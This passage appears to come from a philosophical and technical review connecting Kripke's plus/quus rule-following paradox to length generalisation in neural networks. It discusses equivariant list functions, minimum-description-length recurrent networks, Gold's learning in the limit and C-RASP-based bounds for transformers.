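In Barman and colleagues' summary of Kripke's own solution, an answer counts as correct because it stands up to a community's practice of correction. They point out that other people keep correcting a speaker, whereas a benchmark compares a model's answers with a fixed record.

Li (2025), in *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following*, starts from the tests people use in practice. We give children exams to check that they have learned to add, and we test chips to check that they do what their designers intended. These tests don't refute the sceptic, but they give what Li calls an "operational guarantee", which is usually all we want.

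It is harder to say what a language model should have to do to earn the same guarantee. Li observes that a nine-year-old can pass a multiplication exam by multiplying four-digit numbers perfectly. OpenAI's o1-mini could do that too, but it got only 69.2 per cent right when multiplying six-digit numbers by eight-digit ones. We don't ask children to do this, and if we did, most would make mistakes or lose patience. If we conclude from this score that the model can't multiply, it isn't obvious why the child should pass.

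When a child adds, we look at the working as well as the answer, and we forgive a few slips if the method is right, because the same method would work for longer numbers. Li doubts that we can treat a model's written steps this way, since they are just more output and may not show how it reached the answer. For example, Qwen3-32B got the right answer to 55900 + 40560, but its written steps do not explain how.

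The comparison with chips suggests a stricter standard of accuracy. A processor that adds 64-bit numbers has a stated limit, and nobody considers it faulty for being unable to add longer numbers in a single operation. McLeish and colleagues' networks have a similar limit at about 120 digits. But a processor that got one sum in a hundred wrong would fail its tests, even though a child with the same score would easily pass.

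## Learners for which short examples settle every length

A network that gets many long sums right might still fail on a longer one. Only a proof can cover every length, and a proof needs a restriction on what the network could be computing. For the digit-by-digit adder, a limit on the number of states was enough. Researchers have found other restrictions under which short examples settle all longer ones, and one group started from quus.

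### One example that settles every list

Lewis, Ghani and colleagues (2025) retell Kripke's story in *Filter Equivariant Functions*, then move from numbers to lists. Suppose a function called reverse maps [2, 3] to [3, 2]. We expect it to map [2, 4, 3] to [3, 4, 2], but a quus-like rival could fit the first example and leave [2, 4, 3] unchanged. Lewis and colleagues look for general conditions that exclude the rival.

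A function on lists is map-equivariant if replacing the items before or after applying the function gives the same result. For example, reversing [2, 3] and then adding 1 to each item gives [4, 3], and so does adding 1 first and then reversing. This must hold for every replacement rule, so the function can't depend on what the items are. A function is filter-equivariant if deleting items before or after applying it gives the same result. The deletion must be by value, so if we delete one 4, we delete every 4.

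Suppose that reverse meets both conditions, and that the only answer we know is reverse [2, 3] = [3, 2]. By replacing 3 with 4, or 2 with 4, we get two more:

> reverse [2, 4] = [4, 2]
>
> reverse [4, 3] = [3, 4]

If we delete 4 from the answer to reverse [2, 4, 3], we must get reverse [2, 3], which is [3, 2]. Deleting 3 must leave [4, 2], and deleting 2 must leave [3, 4]. The only list that fits is [3, 4, 2]. The rival's answer fails because deleting 4 from it leaves [2, 3] instead of [3, 2].

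The same reasoning works for longer lists, since the answers for pairs fix the order of any two items. (If an item occurs twice, we can label the copies, apply the function and remove the labels. Removing the labels is another replacement.) Suppose a rival function reverses lists of up to 56 items and leaves longer ones unchanged. If we give it 57 different items and then delete all but two from its output, those two are still in their original order, when they should have swapped.

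Lewis and colleagues prove that only two functions meet both conditions and return each item exactly once: reverse, and the function that leaves every list unchanged. We need the example only to determine which of the two we have.

Filter-equivariance alone is not enough for short examples to settle every length. Sorting a list into ascending order is filter-equivariant but not map-equivariant, and Lewis and colleagues prove that the outputs of a filter-equivariant function on lists with at most two different values determine all its other outputs. But values can repeat, so these lists can be of any length. A function that deletes every value occurring 57 times or more and keeps the rest of the list is filter-equivariant, because deleting the 4s doesn't change the number of 3s. On every list of up to 56 items, it agrees with the function that returns every list unchanged, so filter-equivariance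 does not exclude this quus-like rival.

Addition doesn't fit this framework because, as Lewis and colleagues point out, neighbouring columns affect each other through the carry. Deleting the units column from 68 + 57 leaves 6 + 5 = 11, but deleting the units digit from the sum, 125, leaves 12. They hope a more general version of their conditions could allow for the carry.

They don't claim to have answered Kripke, and they concede that a sceptic could also question the symmetries. For example, perhaps "delete" has always meant "quelete", which is to remove the chosen items from lists of up to 56 items and do nothing to longer lists. The rival that stops reversing at 57 items gives the same result whether we quelete before or after applying it. We can exclude this rival only if we mean deleting rather than queleting, and the sceptic will ask what makes it true that we do.

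### Networks that are cheap to describe

Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, put the restriction in the training objective. A recurrent network reads its input one item at a time and passes some values on to the next step. They looked for the network that minimised the sum of two lengths, both measured in bits:

> |G| + |D:G|

|G| is the length of a description of the network, which lists its units, connections and weights. |D:G| is the length needed to record the training answers with the help of the network's predictions. An answer that the network predicts with certainty costs nothing, and one to which it gives a probability of a half costs one bit. A network that stores every answer predicts the training set well but has a long description, while a very small network has a short description but usually predicts badly.

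This sum counts against quus-like rivals. An adder that stops carrying after column 57 needs extra parts to keep track of the columns, and on short training examples it predicts no better than an ordinary adder. In Lan and colleagues' code, the number 57 alone takes 13 bits.

Lan and colleagues used a genetic algorithm because ordinary training can't add or remove units. They started with 125,000 random networks and, for 25,000 generations, replaced networks that scored badly with altered copies of those that scored well.

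In one task, the network had to predict the next symbol in strings like aaabbb, where a run of a's comes before an equal run of b's. Other tasks used three equal runs, twice as many b's as a's, balanced brackets, and n a's followed by m b's and n + m c's, which is addition by tallying. For each of these, Lan and colleagues found a network small enough to understand completely, and proved by hand that it was right about which symbols could come next in strings of any length. The search did not find a perfect network for four equal runs or for two kinds of bracket. In the task with two kinds of bracket, a network they had built by hand scored better than the one the search found, so the failure was due to the search rather than the objective.

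For addition, the network read two binary numbers column by column, lowest bit first. Lan and colleagues trained it on 400 pairs of numbers, none above 20, and it was right on all 62,500 test pairs, which used larger numbers. The best standard recurrent network reached 79.4 per cent. In each column, their network does the following:

> total = first bit + second bit + incoming carry
>
> new carry = total ÷ 2, rounded down
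>
> bit to write = total − 2 × new carry

The proof that this works at every length is by induction from each column to the next, like the proof for the digit-by-digit adder. In the first column, the incoming carry is 0, as it should be, because the values the network passes on start at 0. Now suppose that the carry into some column is right. The total is then the true total for that column, and there are only four possibilities:

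| Total | New carry | Bit to write |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 0 |
| **1** | 0 | 1 |
| **2** | 1 | 0 |
| **3** | 1 | 1 |

Both values are right in all four cases, so the carry into the next column is also right. The network is therefore right in every column, even though its training numbers had at most five bits.

This network rounds the carry to exactly 0 or 1 at each column, so the carry can't fade as it may in a Neural GPU. A longer sum also needs no more memory. By contrast, the network for equal runs of a's and b's adds 1 to a counter for each a and subtracts 1 for each b, so the proof assumes a counter that can hold any whole number. With standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, counting in ones stops working at 2^53, or about 9 × 10^15. Beyond that, the proof describes an ideal network rather than the physical one, and Kripke's argument about machines applies again.

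Lan and colleagues tried other objectives on the a's and b's. When they left out |G|, the network grew to 126 hidden units and gave zero probability to symbols that could come next. A penalty on the squares of the weights, which is closely related to weight decay, reduced the network to six units but did not remove that fault. With the full objective, one hidden unit was enough.

However, the length of a description depends on the code. In Lan and colleagues' code, making a unit round down adds only four bits, and their adder relies on this. Someone else could design a code that gives a short description to a unit that carries only as far as column 57, and a rival might then have the shortest description overall. But the choice of code affects only which network the search finds. The proof is about the network that Lan and colleagues did find, and it holds whatever code they used.

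### Settling on plus without knowing it

In 1967 Gold described a weaker kind of success, called learning in the limit. A learner names a hypothesis after each new example, and it succeeds if it eventually names the right one and never changes it again. For a great many problems, a learner can do this simply by going through a list of hypotheses and naming the first that fits every example so far.

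Suppose the list starts with plus and continues with quus cut off at 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the learner sees sums in order of size. If the true function is plus, the learner names plus at the start and never changes. If the true function is quus with a cut-off of 57, the learner names plus until it sees 57 + 0 = 5, then switches to the correct version of quus. In both cases it settles on the true function after finitely many examples.

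However, a learner that names plus can never tell whether it has finished, because the next sum might reveal a higher cut-off. Gold also defined a stricter standard, finite identification, in which the learner gives no answer until it is certain, and that answer must be right. Chen and colleagues point out that this is possible only if every function on the list has some finite set of examples that no other function on the list fits. The sums 56 + 0 = 56 and 57 + 0 = 5 form such a set for quus with a cut-off of 57. Plus has no such set, so this learner could become certain of quus but never of plus.

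That would change if the learner knew the highest possible cut-off. If the learner knows that any cut-off is at most 1,000, the single example 1,000 + 0 = 1,000 rules out every version of quus. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that a learner can know when to stop if it knows a limit on the complexity of the true function and someone can calculate how long the examples need to be.

### Transformers and programs that count

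*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proves that a form of learning in the limit is possible for transformers on tasks that can be programmed in C-RASP, a small programming language based on what transformers can do. A C-RASP program can count how many symbols of a given kind have appeared so far, and it can add, subtract and compare these counts. For example, a single program can test whether brackets balance in a string of any length by checking that closing brackets do not outnumber opening ones at any position and that the two counts are equal at the end.

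The theorem is about an idealised learner that, for each length n, receives the right answers for all inputs of up to n/2 symbols. The learner then chooses a transformer that can read n symbols, fits all those answers and has nearly the lowest possible complexity. The measure of complexity includes the number of layers, the size of the weights and the amount of attention between distant positions. Huang and colleagues prove that if a C-RASP program exists for the task, the chosen transformer is right for all inputs of up to n symbols once n is large enough.

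The proof works because the limit on complexity leaves only finitely many algorithms to consider. Each wrong algorithm fails at some length, so once the examples are long enough to include a failure of each, only right ones remain. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) explains that such guarantees apply to a sequence of transformers that converge on one algorithm, not to any particular transformer.

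C-RASP can express quus-like rivals. One program can accept strings with more a's than b's, and another can accept the same strings only if they contain fewer than 57 a's. To avoid the second program, the learner needs a preference for simplicity and long enough examples. Ordinary training doesn't explicitly minimise Huang and colleagues' measure, and it uses only a sample of the short inputs. Even so, in their experiments and in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026), whether a task has a C-RASP program is a good guide to whether transformers succeed on longer inputs.

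Addition in its usual layout has no such program. Imagine someone who can see only the second of two 1,000-digit numbers and has to write their sum. They would need to be told the whole first number, which takes about 3,300 bits. Huang and colleagues prove that in the idealised transformers behind their guarantee, the second half of an input of length 2N depends on the first half through at most C log N bits, where C is fixed for each transformer. For long enough numbers, this is too few. (It doesn't follow that every transformer will fail at long addition, only that this theorem offers no guarantee.)

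Pairing the digits in columns does not solve the problem. A sum ends with a carry if some column starts one and every later column passes it along. Huang and colleagues prove that no C-RASP program of the kind they consider can recognise a pattern of this form, in which a b (here, a column that starts a carry) has only e's (columns that pass one along) after it. The difficulty disappears if each digit of the answer is written next to its column. If 4 and 5 gave 0, a carry must have come in, so another must go out, and a program can work this out from the previous column alone. Whether the guarantee covers addition therefore depends on how we write the sums.

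### How long the examples must be

Huang and colleagues do not say how large n has to be. Chen and colleagues ask how long the examples must be for a learner that always picks the simplest program that fits. In one sense the answer is easy, because there are only finitely many programs up to a given complexity, and any two that compute different functions disagree on some string. If we take the shortest such string for each pair, the longest of these has the length we need.

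The example length needed must depend on the numbers written into the program, because a program that changes its rule at 57 a's behaves normally on shorter strings. Chen and colleagues prove that for a simple class of one-layer C-RASP programs, this length grows no faster than T², where T is the largest number in the program. For a restricted class of two-layer programs, the bound is T raised to a power proportional to the number of counts in the first layer.

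*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* proves that no computable formula can give a sufficient length for two-layer programs in general. For any equation built from whole numbers by adding and multiplying, there is a C-RASP program that accepts exactly the strings that encode a solution, so it rejects every string if the equation has no solution. A formula for a sufficient length would tell us how far to search before concluding that there is no solution, but mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can decide whether every such equation has one.

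Even a simple equation can have a very large smallest solution. The smallest positive whole numbers for which x² = 61y² + 1 are x = 1,766,319,049 and y = 226,153,980. A program that checks whether a string encodes such a solution, with one symbol for each unit of x, rejects every string of fewer than 1.7 billion symbols, as would a program that rejects everything. Neither program was designed as a rival to the other, but they are related like plus and quus, and the length at which they first differ is not obvious from the equation.

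Real computers store numbers with limited precision. If a transformer also rounds the numbers inside its attention, it can count only up to some threshold, and *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* proves that there is then a computable bound on how long the examples need to be. In the worst case, the bound is exponential in the length of the program. A program that accepts only a string of exactly n a's can be short, because n in binary takes only about log₂ n bits. Ten more bits in the program can therefore make the necessary example a thousand times longer.

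These are worst cases, and transformers that succeed on longer inputs often do so after training on fairly short examples. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) treats this contrast as a puzzle for the theory and offers a polynomial bound if we measure strings in compressed form, so that a thousand a's in a row count as a short string.

### Whether words keep their meaning

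Barman and colleagues conclude that learning in the limit does not answer Kripke. They describe a learner that accepts a universal statement, such as "all the numbers in this sequence are positive", until it meets a counterexample, and so changes its mind at most once. They object that this assumes the words keep the same meaning as the sequence grows, which the sceptic disputes. If "positive" meant "above zero" for the first 56 numbers and "below zero" after that, then −3 in 60th place would not be a counterexample.

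The objection applies to the learner with plus at the top of its list. That learner eventually names the right hypothesis only if "plus" already stands for addition on sums it has not reached. The objection still applies if the learner is a computer program whose hypotheses are pieces of code rather than words. The theorem assumes that each piece of code computes one definite function on all inputs, and Kripke, in his argument about machines, questions what makes that true of a physical computer. Barman and colleagues seem right that Gold's result doesn't answer the sceptic. It was meant to show which hypothesis a learner will reach, not what gives the hypothesis its meaning.

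Still, these results limit what the sceptic can say. As with the limit on an adder's states, the sceptic has to attack the restriction, and the strength of that attack depends on the learner. A researcher can inspect every unit and connection in Lan and colleagues' adder, which leaves the sceptic with questions about wear and malfunction. For a transformer trained in the ordinary way, nobody has shown that training imposes the restriction at all. And if a person appeals to a condition such as filter-equivariance to explain what they mean by "reverse", they have to mean something by "delete", which is no easier to explain.
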